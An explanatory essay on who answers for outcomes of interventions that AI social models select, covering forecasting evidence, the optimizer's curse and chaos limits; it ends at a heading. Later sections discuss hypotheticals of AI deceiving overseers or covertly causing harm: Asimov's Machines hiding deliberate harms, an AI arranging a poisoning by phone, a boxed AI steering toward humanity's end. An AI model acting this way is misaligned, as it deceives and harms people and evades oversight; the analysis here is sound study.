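# Accountability for outcomes of interventions selected by AI models of social systems

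## What it means for a model to select an intervention, and for someone to answer for it

Governments, firms and political campaigns use models to predict how people will respond to a new rule, price or message. An AI system can do part of this work, and it can also take a result that somebody wants and return the action it predicts will achieve it. An intervention here is an action that someone takes to change how a social system behaves. A social model is any AI system that people use to predict how people or institutions will respond to an intervention, whether it simulates them individually or forecasts the overall result directly.

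*LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) divides the older methods of prediction into two groups. Aggregate statistical models capture past correlations but do not explain why people behaved as they did. Agent-based models simulate individual decision makers, but a researcher has to write their decision rules by hand, which works only where behaviour is already well understood. The newer approach replaces these rules with a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of human text. The researcher describes a person to the model and asks what that person would do.

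Three questions are easily confused: whether an intervention will have the effect the model predicts, whether it did cause what happened, and who must answer for the result. A city may have an accurate forecast and still be unable to show, a year later, that its action made the difference. It may also be able to prove what caused the result but find that nobody is to blame for it.

### How a system selects an intervention

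The basic procedure has five steps.

1. A person states an objective, such as fewer evictions, and sets limits, such as a budget or a list of actions that the law forbids.
2. The system generates candidate actions, or takes them from a list that people have drawn up.
3. The social model predicts the result of each candidate.
4. A scoring rule turns each predicted result into a single number, and the system returns the candidate with the highest one.
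5. An official approves that candidate, or has arranged beforehand for the system to put it into effect without asking.

The system returns the action *a*, out of the permitted set *A*, for which S(Ŷ(*a*)) is largest, where Ŷ(*a*) is the predicted result of the action and S is the scoring rule. People decide which actions *A* contains and which results S scores highly; the social model supplies only Ŷ. Even if its predictions were perfect, a different S could lead the system to return a different action.

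Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, looked for policies against three harms of generative AI in the media, including political manipulation. Members of the public had proposed the candidate measures, such as news publishers being open about any use of AI in their stories. A policy against political manipulation could include or omit each of 31 measures, which gives 2³¹ combinations, or just over 2 billion. Scoring them all was impractical, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method that scores a batch of combinations, recombines the better ones and repeats.

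To score a combination of measures, a language model first rewrites three short stories about the harm as though the measures were in force. A second model, which the researchers had aligned with ratings by members of the public, then estimates how much less severe and less widespread the harm has become. The score is F = αM − βC + γD, where M is the reduction in perceived harm, C is the cost and D is the public's support for the measures. Whoever runs the search sets the weights α, β and γ.

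With equal weights, the search returned a few cheap and popular measures. When harm reduction had the most weight, it returned a large and varied set. Neither set is the correct one. Barnett and colleagues stress that they use "optimum" only in a mathematical sense, and they leave policymakers to judge whether a policy would work. The results also depended on human judgments other than the weights. The researchers rated the cost of every measure themselves, and their independent ratings agreed only moderately. They also decided that severity should count for 0.65 of the harm score and the number of people affected for 0.35.

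An official who receives only the policy a model selected would have no reason to ask about some of the human choices behind it, such as the wording of a prompt. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model acted as a tax planner for 100 simulated workers. The researchers gave each worker a short biography and a skill level drawn from a distribution fitted to US census data. The planner proposed changes to seven tax brackets, the workers adjusted their hours, and the program computed social welfare and kept a record of the best schedules so far. The researchers capped the size of each change and chose the welfare formula, which divides each worker's utility by their pre-tax income, so that the utility of someone who earns $20,000 counts five times as much as that of someone who earns $100,000. Most readers would recognise the choice of formula as a political decision.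 A less obvious choice was a sentence in the planner's prompt that told it to settle on a good schedule once it had found one. When the researchers deleted that sentence, welfare fell from 84.9% to 63.0% of the optimum.

Systems differ in how much they leave for a person to decide. *PolicySim* (2026) uses a bandit algorithm, which tries out options on simulated users and shifts towards those that work better, to adjust an intervention policy before anyone applies it to real people. *Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives* (2026) describes a public platform, Onelink-Community, where an operator enters a policy idea, simulated residents react, and a report on their reactions becomes the starting point for a revised policy. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) lets policymakers intervene in a running simulation, inspect how individual agents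 and crowds behave, and compare the resulting branches side by side. Comparing branches gives a policymaker a chance to notice side effects that a single recommendation might not mention.

### The payment date: an invented example

The following case and its figures are invented. A city asks a model how to reduce evictions among 100,000 households that receive a benefit. The model advises moving the payment date so that the money arrives shortly before rent is due. An official reads a summary of the advice and approves it.

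Over the next year evictions fall, but lenders change their terms in response to the new date. More households borrow, and more of them fail to repay.

| Share of the 100,000 households | Year before | Year after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evicted | 4.0% (4,000) | 3.0% (3,000) | 1,000 fewer |
| Defaulted on a loan | 3.0% (3,000) | 4.5% (4,500) | 1,500 more |

The model's full output predicted the lenders' response. The summary that reached the official left it out.

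These before-and-after figures do not prove on their own that the new date caused either change. Even if it caused both, and the model had forecast both exactly, whether the date was good advice depends on how defaults are weighed against evictions. The city asked only about evictions, so a default counted for zero and the new date scored 1,000 households saved. If a default counts for some fraction *w* of an eviction, the score becomes 1,000 − 1,500*w*, which is positive only when *w* is below two-thirds. Anyone who thinks a default is more than two-thirds as bad as an eviction should therefore have preferred to keep the old date. The model could not determine the right value of *w*, and nobody at the city had considered it.

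People made at least three decisions that affected the outcome: what to ask for, what to put in the summary, and whether to approve. If software produced the summary, someone still decided how it should do so. The lenders and the households also made decisions. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, a largely conceptual paper, observe that a local intervention in a complex system may reshape the conditions for later decisions. That is a fair description of what the new date did to the loan market.

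In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers called Machines manage the world economy, and what look like small errors by the Machines keep harming members of a movement against them. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the errors are deliberate and that the Machines hide their intent from people to avoid anger and resistance. The invented city is in a better position because the full output included the forecast about the lenders from the start.

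### Moral responsibility, accountability and liability

Calling the official "responsible" for the defaults could mean several things, one of which is moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), a person or group is generally morally responsible when their voluntary actions have morally significant outcomes that make it appropriate to blame or praise them.

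A person can be accountable without having done anything wrong. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which is a body or person such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, though the forum need not impose any. If the city published the model's full output online but no particular body had the task of examining it, the city would be transparent but not accountable by this definition.

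Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or to bear a penalty for it. Its conditions vary with the branch of law. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) lists four for negligence in common law countries: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm falls within the scope of the duty. The paper uses "moral accountability" to mean deserving blame, which is closer to moral responsibility as defined above than to Bovens's relationship between actor and forum.

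People confuse the three because they often, but not always, go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case from the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn. A programmer wrote the code that moved an X-ray device up and down a pole to whatever height a technician set. He solved the problem he had been given but did not consider that a patient might be in the way. A technician later set the device to tabletop height with a patient underneath, and the device crushed the patient. Gotterbarn holds that the programmer had a moral responsibility to consider that risk, even though the law may not have required it.

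Conversely, a person may have to answer for what someone else did. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's wrong even if the employer was not at fault. In a parliamentary system, a minister may take all the blame before parliament for what subordinates did. Bovens notes that this arrangement meets moral objections once the forum punishes the minister, because the penalty may be out of proportion to what the minister personally did.

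Liability can also fall on too few people. In 2018 a self-driving Uber vehicle with a safety driver on board killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. Porter and colleagues point out that she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had argued in the 1990s that people tend to stop looking for who is liable once they find one person, and everyone else escapes blame, whereas accountability extends to all who had a part in the outcome.

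### When a person is morally responsible

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of moral responsibility share at least three conditions. The person must have contributed causally to the outcome. The person must have been free to act otherwise, so someone who was coerced, for example, is excused. And the person must have known, or been in a position to know, what the action might lead to.

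Porter and colleagues define each of these more precisely. A person can contribute causally by being one cause among several, and not necessarily the most important. Their suggested test is whether the act was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. If the new date, the lenders' new terms and the households' borrowing were together enough to produce the extra defaults, but would not have been enough without the new date, then the new date was a cause. Control means that the person could in practice have chosen not to be a cause. Knowledge means that the person was not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. An outcome is attributable to someone who meets these conditions, but they are to blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another.

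Not every philosopher accepts the condition that a person must have caused a harm before they can be blamed for it. Two officials in different cities might approve the same plan on the same information, and lenders might react in a way that causes defaults in only one city. If the condition holds, only the official in that city can be blamed for defaults, and the difference between the two officials is luck. Some philosophers conclude that blame should depend only on what a person controlled and knew. Others reply that nobody can be blamed for an outcome that never occurred, though the decision may still be open to criticism.

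In the city's case, different parties meet different conditions. The official contributed to the outcome by approving the plan and was free to refuse it, but had not read about the lenders, and it is debatable whether he or she should have asked for the full output. Whoever prepared the summary could have known about the lenders but did not approve anything. The lenders knew what they were doing with their terms but may not have known why the payment date had moved. Most philosophers do not regard present computer systems, such as the model, as moral agents. Porter and colleagues hold this view because such systems cannot choose not to act as they do. If no one met all the conditions for an outcome that seems to call for someone to be responsible, philosophers would call this a responsibility gap.

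If the city council has the power to question the official and to act on what it hears, then the official is accountable to it and owes it an explanation of why a summary seemed enough, whether or not anyone is to blame. A household that defaulted and sued the city for compensation in negligence would have to show that the city owed it a duty of care covering losses of this kind, that the city breached the duty, and that the breach caused the default.

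## How well AI systems predict what an intervention will do

The official who approved the new payment date relied on a forecast, and how often such forecasts are right depends on what the system has to predict. Researchers have tested AI systems on the average effects of interventions, events such as election results, the lives of individuals and the behaviour of groups. The results differ so much that a good score on one is weak evidence about the others.

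### Average effects

Most of the evidence concerns treatment effects, which are the differences between what happens with an intervention and what would have happened without it. Experimenters measure a treatment effect by giving the intervention to people chosen at random and comparing them with the rest. Researchers test a model by having it predict this difference, preferably for experiments whose results came out after its training data ended.

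Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published one such test in *Nature* in July 2026. They assembled 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In a survey experiment, experimenters randomly assign each respondent a version of a text or question and compare the answers between versions. The team gave GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, the materials of each experiment and profiles of invented participants, and had it answer as each of them. They calculated the predicted effect as the difference between the average simulated answers in two conditions.

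GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, about as strongly as people's pooled forecasts did. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted when its training data ended. In a second archive, made up of 15 megastudies (large experiments that compare many interventions at once), the correlation across 606 effects was lower but still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

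GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, in taz, reports that it overstated them by about a factor of two and that human forecasters exaggerate in the same way. Correlation does not measure this error. If every predicted effect were double the true one, the correlation would be perfect, but a city that used the predictions to weigh benefits against costs would still pay for measures that were not worth it.

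*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measures how much the exaggeration matters. It compares GPT-4 with a baseline that always predicts no effect, using 156 comparisons from the same archive, for which the correlation was 0.81. GPT-4's squared error was 10% lower than the baseline's. After each prediction was rescaled by a factor estimated from the other experiments, the error was 66% lower than the baseline's. GPT-4's predictions were good at distinguishing larger effects from smaller ones, but real results were needed to estimate how large the effects were.

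Newer models make smaller errors when researchers ask them directly for the size of an effect. In the November working paper *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the documents in which economists register what they intend to test and measure. The models had no internet access and had to state the effect on each outcome as a number. Vivalt used only papers whose results first became public in 2026, after each model's knowledge cutoff, as stated by its developer. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, almost all of them on randomised trials.

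Vivalt puts effects on wages and test scores on one scale by expressing them in standard deviations. The standard deviation of an outcome measures how much it varies from person to person. If monthly incomes in a group have a standard deviation of $1,000, an intervention that raises the average by $50 has an effect of 0.05 standard deviations.

GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the comparison, was eligible for 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, and its mean error was 0.098 standard deviations.

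| Forecast | Mean squared error, 862 questions | After removing chance variation in the trials' own results, 538 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| No effect, every time | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

Astra clearly beat both benchmarks, including the average of the other papers, which relies on results that nobody would have had at the time of the forecast. It did only slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model that scored 0.0226 on the same 862 questions. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the reported effect 80% of the time, and the ranges from five of the six models contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time.

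For a rare outcome, an error of 0.053 standard deviations can represent a lot of people. When 4% of households are evicted in a year, the standard deviation of eviction is √(0.04 × 0.96), or about 0.196. The invented city's fall of one percentage point, or 1,000 households, is therefore an effect of 0.051 standard deviations. A forecast with Astra's median error would be wrong by about 1,040 households, slightly more than the entire improvement. Errors on rare outcomes may well be smaller than the median, because the effects are usually smaller too, but the city would need to know the error for outcomes like eviction to tell whether the forecast was useful.

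Vivalt acknowledges that the sample is selective, since the questions cover only outcomes for which a paper later reported a result that matched the registration closely enough. Well-documented studies may be the easiest to forecast, and models tended to do better when the registration was longer. Results may also have leaked into the training data, but the models still beat the benchmark after Vivalt removed the papers they had forecast most accurately, where leakage would be most likely.

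A model that is accurate on average could also be poor at predicting surprising effects. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested language models on 40 cases from policy evaluations, in which peer-reviewed research had established the policy's effects. The models could use causal knowledge, but they failed when the right answer was counterintuitive. The effects of a payment date that keeps people in their homes but also pushes them into debt may be counterintuitive in this way.

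### Realistic answers can give the wrong effect

Researchers who simulate people often have no experiment to compare the simulation with, so they check whether the simulated answers look like those of real people. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests whether this check indicates how accurately a simulation predicts effects.

A model can predict levels of support accurately and still get an intervention's effect wrong. Suppose an intervention raises average support for a policy from 50 to 52 on a 100-point scale. One model predicts 51 both with and without the intervention, so it is within one point each time but misses the effect. Another predicts 40 without the intervention and 42 with it. Both of its predictions are 10 points too low, but it gets the effect right because the errors cancel when one prediction is subtracted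 from the other.

Li and Ji tested three language models on data from a climate experiment that had tested 11 interventions with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The models received participants' profiles and predicted each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policy and environmental action. Their predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100, close to the 23 to 24 points for two ordinary regressions fitted to human data. Their predictions of average treatment effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error. Across countries, accuracy on individual answers was almost unrelated to accuracy on treatment effects, with a correlation of 0.10.

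Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers increased errors about treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. That prompt included examples of how similar people had responded. For one model's predictions of environmental action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

The errors were largest for action, perhaps partly because the models seem to have overstated how closely people's actions follow their opinions. Among the real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and action against it was only 0.11. In the simulated answers it was 0.39, and it reached 0.75 when the prompt told the model to reason from a psychological theory that links values to behaviour. The same error would be serious in the city's model, since evictions and defaults depend on what households and lenders do.

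Li and Ji tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which are older and much smaller than the best models in Vivalt's study, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to current systems. Vivalt also asked models for the effect itself, whereas Li and Ji simulated individuals and calculated the effect by subtraction. The two studies' results do not contradict each other. Even if the simulated residents are lifelike, a city that wants to trust a simulation still needs evidence that its predicted effects are accurate.

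### Events

AI systems have achieved their most impressive results in forecasting tournaments. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) created ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding questions about future events so that no system can have read the answers. At the time, the models were significantly less accurate than superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system came from Cassi AI, a British startup.

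"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the data could not rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing equal accuracy. The institute also warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has since relied on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time. It planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that even in 2024 the comparison did not show superforecasters at their best. They worked largely alone and hardly revised their forecasts, although they normally rely heavily on discussion and revision. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but its point about method is fair.

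Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters see the current market price with each question, so they can copy it. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether 527 entries on the benchmark improved on the price. After allowing for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did demonstrably better. The superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came close but did not pass this test either.

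Dominus also compared the benchmark's own baseline models with and without the market price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, while answering 50% to every question would have scored 50. Those baseline models lack the search tools of the leading systems, so the comparison understates what the best systems can do. But nobody trades on how a new payment date would affect evictions in one city, so a model asked about it has no price to use.

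More recent contests have also been close. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time on 5 September 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by about 20 points.

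A model that selects interventions needs to predict what difference they make, which even a good forecaster of events may be unable to do. Suppose that cities tend to move payment dates when rents are rising quickly. A good forecaster might correctly predict that evictions will go up in cities that move the date, even if moving it prevents some evictions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes conditional forecasts (what will happen if some event occurs) from causal forecasts (what difference that event makes).

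There is little evidence on how well AI systems answer conditional or causal questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions in late 2025 and found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, Cassi has since said that it is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions, but this is the company's assessment of its own product. For causal questions, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on to see what difference it made, which a city cannot do when it changes its payment date.

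### Individual lives

Forecasts about particular people have a poor record. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, 160 research teams used machine learning and years of data on families with unmarried parents to predict how those families would fare. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* summarises a working paper by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who notes that the models did "only slightly better" than chance. He infers that so many interacting factors shape a life that much of it is unpredictable in practice. He allows that a powerful system with rich data might give an accurate range of probabilities, even where it cannot predict what will happen.

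Large language models have not improved prediction much, even for trivial behaviour. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* describes a study from September 2026 in which 27 models predicted how 1,511 adults in Serbia would react to social media posts. The predictions matched the real reactions 70.7% of the time on average, while always guessing the most common reaction would have been right about 79.3% of the time.

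In a second test, the best models only had to predict whether a person would like or dislike a post. Their accuracy, averaged over likes and dislikes, was about 65.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. More detailed profiles of the person barely helped. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports that digital twins, which are models built to answer as a particular person would, do not yet reproduce that person's views either.

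A model that predicts individual outcomes poorly can still forecast averages well. Whether one household is evicted may depend on an illness or a quarrel with the landlord, but over 100,000 households the effects of such events largely cancel out. The city could therefore have good reason to expect 1,000 fewer evictions even if it couldn't identify any household that the new date would save from eviction. The effects don't cancel out when one cause moves many households in the same direction, as the lenders' new terms did.

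### Simulated societies

In a simulated society, agents react to one another as well as to the intervention, so an error in one agent's behaviour can spread to the others. The simulation's result can be trusted only if the individual agents behave like the people they represent. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, a preprint on replacing human subjects with simulated ones, concludes that simulated answers can sometimes approximate human behaviour but are unreliable.

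Shao and colleagues argue that some apparent successes are also weaker evidence than they seem. Researchers often count a simulation as validated if its effect is close enough to the human one. In the GPT-4 archive, 58 of the 156 predictions were within 0.20 standard deviations of the human effect. But in 42 of those 58 cases, the human effect was so close to zero that a prediction of no effect would also have passed.

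The other 16 are good evidence that GPT-4 was responding to the interventions, since a simulation that did not respond to them would have produced only one or two by luck. But reporting 58 matches would greatly exaggerate how much anyone had learned from them.

The same problem appears with a much newer model. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate the participants in two experiments that told people how many others shared their concern about climate change. On three of four planned comparisons, the simulated effect on what people intended to do matched the human effect, but a prediction of no effect would have matched it too. The simulated participants' beliefs about other people's views shifted by only 0.065 standard deviations, against 0.351 among real participants. The researchers singled out this comparison of beliefs after seeing the data, so it needs to be replicated. If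 it is, the simulation matched the effect on intentions without the change in beliefs that was supposed to produce it, and there would be little reason to trust its predictions for a different message.

Human data also limit how precisely anyone can check a simulation. Shao and colleagues calculate that confirming a match to within 0.10 standard deviations requires a human experiment with more than about 540 participants in each of its two groups. Few experiments on whole communities could be that large. If an intervention changes an entire city at once, each city counts as one participant, so the same calculation would require more than a thousand cities.

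*No Note Is an Island* (2026) tested predictions about the effects of five policy changes on Weibo Annotations, a feature of the Chinese social network Weibo that lets users add fact-checking notes. Because there was no version of Weibo without the changes to compare against, the researchers used a statistical model fitted to earlier activity to estimate what would have happened without each one. They classed the difference between the actual and estimated outcomes as an increase, a decrease or no real change. This gave them 40 questions on which to test language models and 12 people who knew the feature.

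The design is sensible and closer to the city's problem than a survey experiment is. But the "correct" answers are themselves estimates, and the researchers chose the 20% threshold for a real change after looking at how it would divide the answers. The 40 questions also cover only five policies, so a model that predicted the effects of one policy well could get a good part of its score from that policy alone.

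### Why choosing is harder than forecasting

Most of these studies score a model on every question it answers. A city that uses a model to select an intervention acts only on the model's highest prediction, which is more likely than the others to be too high.

Suppose a model compares 100 candidate actions, none of which has any effect. The errors in its raw estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.12 (the square root of 0.0145, Astra's squared error in the last column of the table above). The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the action with the highest estimate will on average appear to have an effect of about 0.30 (2.51 × 0.12) when its true effect is zero.

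Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. The bias comes from picking the highest estimate, and it grows with the number of candidates. It arises even when the model is unbiased and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. With 10 useless actions, the best would seem to have an effect of 0.18, and with 1,000 it would be 0.39. Barnett and colleagues' search for media policies had more than two billion combinations to choose from. Many of those combinations shared most of their measures, and so probably most of their errors. This formula would overstate the problem there, because an error that raises every candidate's estimate equally does not affect which one is picked.

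The invented city could have made this mistake even with a far more precise model. Suppose its estimates of the change in evictions typically erred by only 0.4 percentage points, or 400 households. If it had compared 100 useless actions, the best of them would have appeared to prevent about 1,000 evictions, the same number as the fall that followed the new payment date. An official who saw only the forecast for that action could not tell that it was useless.

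The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the typical effect of similar interventions. If true effects vary around zero with variance τ² and the errors have variance σ², the best forecast is the raw estimate multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²). This factor is one half when true effects and errors each have a standard deviation of 0.12. The highest raw estimate among 100 candidates would then be about 0.43, and that candidate's true effect would average 0.21. If none of the candidates has any effect, τ² is zero, so every corrected forecast is also zero.

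Calibrated forecasts effectively include this correction already. If forecasts are calibrated, then interventions with a forecast effect of, say, 0.2 have true effects that average 0.2. Someone who picks the intervention with the highest calibrated forecast will often get a smaller effect than forecast, but the effects will match the forecasts on average.

Vivalt's results are encouraging here. Reported effects rose by about 0.86 for every 1.00 rise in Astra's forecasts, so large forecasts were somewhat too large, but far less than double the reported effects. If the city could count on the same relationship, it could correct for the overestimate.

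Vivalt measured calibration on interventions that economists had thought worth registering and testing. But a search may generate actions that no economist would have proposed, and it keeps those with the best predicted outcomes. If the model overestimates the benefit of some type of action, the search is likely to select actions of that type, even if they are too rare among registered studies to noticeably worsen the model's average score.

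Astra's errors were also distributed differently from those in the example. Normally distributed errors with the same squared error would have had a median of about 0.10. Astra's median error was 0.053, so most of its forecasts were better than a normal distribution would suggest and a few were much worse. A search for the highest estimate is likely to select forecasts with very large errors when those errors are overestimates.

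The ranking rule also affects which interventions are selected. Vivalt compared ranking interventions by their average forecast with ranking them by the 90th percentile of the forecast, which the effect has a one in ten chance of exceeding. Between 21% and 40% of the interventions in the top tenth changed, depending on the model. Ranking by the 90th percentile could make sense for a researcher who wants to find promising ideas and will test them afterwards. But a city that used it to choose an action for 100,000 households at once would favour the actions with the most uncertain forecasts.

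### Long chains, whole societies and side effects

Evidence is scarcest for the predictions that mattered most in the city's case, including predictions of long chains of effects. Forecasting research concentrates on the near future because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, scientists do not want to wait fifty years for their results. Benchmarks of short-term questions cannot measure how far ahead anyone can predict the effects of a small action, which depends partly on chaos and on how people react to the forecast itself.

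Changes to a whole society are hard to test for a different reason. Of the 39 papers from which Vivalt drew questions, 37 used some form of random assignment, which normally means the intervention reached only some people. If the city had tried the new date on 2,000 households, lenders would have had little reason to change their terms, and the trial might well have shown fewer evictions and no extra defaults. Even a perfect prediction of the trial would have misled the city about what would happen when all 100,000 households switched.

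These tests of treatment effects measure how well a model predicts outcomes that somebody has already thought to ask about. Vivalt took the questions from outcomes that researchers had planned to measure, and the other tests also gave the model an outcome to predict. None of them measures how often a model would warn unprompted of a side effect, such as a response from lenders, or how often such a warning would be a false alarm. Even if the official had read the model's forecast about the lenders, he or she could not have learned from these studies how much weight to give it.

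## Whether a small action can be aimed at a distant outcome

Moving the payment date for 100,000 households is a public decision, and anyone who investigated the later defaults would probably consider it. A trivial act would not attract that attention. The economist David Friedman, in *still more odds and ends*, imagines an AI that calls a number in Tbilisi and hangs up when someone answers. The call sets off a series of effects that no human could calculate, which lead a cook to take the wrong bottle off a shelf and give a head of state something he is allergic to. An investigator who found the call would take it for a wrong number.

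A small action can be aimed at a distant outcome only if small differences grow, because otherwise the action would not affect the outcome. The planner also has to know what those differences will grow into, which becomes harder the faster they grow.

### How fast errors grow

A system is chaotic when small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, multiplying by roughly the same factor in each period until they are as large as the system allows. One of the readers who replied to Friedman illustrates this with two rules for turning a dial, neither of which involves any randomness. The first rule turns the dial by two degrees at every step, so two dials that start 0.01 degrees apart stay 0.01 degrees apart. The second doubles the dial's angle at every step, so the gap between the dials also doubles, until the position of one can't be used to predict the position of the other.

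If errors double at every step, an initial error δ becomes 2ⁿδ after *n* steps. An error of one millionth of a full turn reaches one tenth of a turn when 2ⁿ is 100,000, which takes about 17 steps. Data a thousand times more precise would cut the initial error to one billionth of a turn, which would reach one tenth after about 27 steps. Each thousandfold improvement adds only about ten steps because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000.

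In some systems, better data may help even less. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains that errors about large weather systems double roughly every three days, errors about single clouds double faster, and errors about the eddies inside clouds faster still. A finer model therefore includes errors that grow more quickly. Suppose a model can forecast seven days ahead, halving its grid spacing adds 3.5 days, and each further halving adds half as much time as the one before. The limit is then 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or 14 days, however powerful the computer. Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid flow impose such a limit.

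A model may also fail to show how quickly errors grow. Palmer describes a 2023 test in which Tobias Selz and George Craig ran pairs of weather forecasts from almost identical starting states. The tiny differences grew rapidly in physics-based models, as they should, but hardly grew in an AI model trained on past weather. If a social model had the same flaw, it could return a precise long-range forecast of a trivial act's effects when no such forecast was possible.

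### What a single nudge can change

Suppose a planner can move the doubling dial very slightly before it starts. The effect of this nudge doubles at every step, but so does the planner's error about the dial's starting position. If the nudge is smaller than the error, then by the time its effect is large, the planner cannot predict where the dial will be, and so cannot use the nudge to steer it to a chosen position.

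To calculate the limit, suppose the planner knows only that the dial is somewhere within a range one millionth of a turn wide, with every position equally likely, and can nudge it by one ten-millionth of a turn. The nudge shifts the range by a tenth of its width, so the old and new ranges share nine tenths of their positions. A dial that starts from one of these shared positions behaves the same way afterward whether or not a nudge put it there. The nudge therefore cannot change the probability of any later outcome by more than 10 percentage points. A nudge one thousandth as wide as the range could change it by at most 0.1 points.

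Even that small gain requires the planner to know which outcomes follow from the positions at the two ends of the range. Each end is a ten-millionth of a turn wide and spreads around the whole dial after about 23 doublings. From then on, the nudge has almost no effect on the probability of any outcome.

The 10-point limit depends only on how large the nudge is compared with what the planner does not know about the system, not on the planner's intelligence. A single phone call is tiny compared with what even a very well-informed planner would not know about the people between Tbilisi and the kitchen. The call could still be a cause of the poisoning, in that the cook would have picked the right bottle without it, but the caller could not have planned the poisoning.

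### The argument from chaos

The research group AI Impacts uses chaos to argue that some predictions are impossible for any intelligence. Its *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) discusses a story, which its authors know only by word of mouth, about an AI confined to a box. The AI makes a remark that causes someone to use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet, and this eventually leads to the end of humanity. The paper calls the idea ridiculous because the plan would depend at some point on something inherently unpredictable.

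AI Impacts' *you can't predict a game of pinball* uses the example of a ball bouncing between three discs. Because the discs are round, two balls on almost the same path leave a disc at slightly different angles, and the gap between them grows about fivefold by the next bounce. After 12 bounces, an initial uncertainty the width of an atom grows by a factor of 5¹² (about 244 million) to 2.4 centimetres. That is larger than the radius of a disc, so nobody could predict whether the ball would hit the next disc. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better by measuring the ball more precisely.

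*chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that this kind of argument would also rule out human planning, yet humans manage to plan in a world full of chaotic systems. Showing that a far more intelligent planner would do no better would require showing that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, and there is no good reason to believe they have.

The objection is a sound reply to the claim that chaos makes a superintelligence harmless, but it does not show that a phone call can be aimed at a distant outcome. People plan successfully by relying on the parts of the world they can predict. AI Impacts itself notes that professional pinball players score well by catching the ball and sending it up ramps that return it to them, away from the chaotic part of the board. A capable planner would presumably also choose an action with a short, reliable path to its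 goal.

Chaos can make a system easier to control, because a weak push can have a large effect. According to *Using chaos to guide a spacecraft to the Moon* (2000), NASA used this sensitivity to direct the ISEE-3 spacecraft to a comet with small corrections that needed little fuel. But NASA knew the relevant forces very well, and it could keep tracking the spacecraft and correcting its course.

### Control by repeated correction

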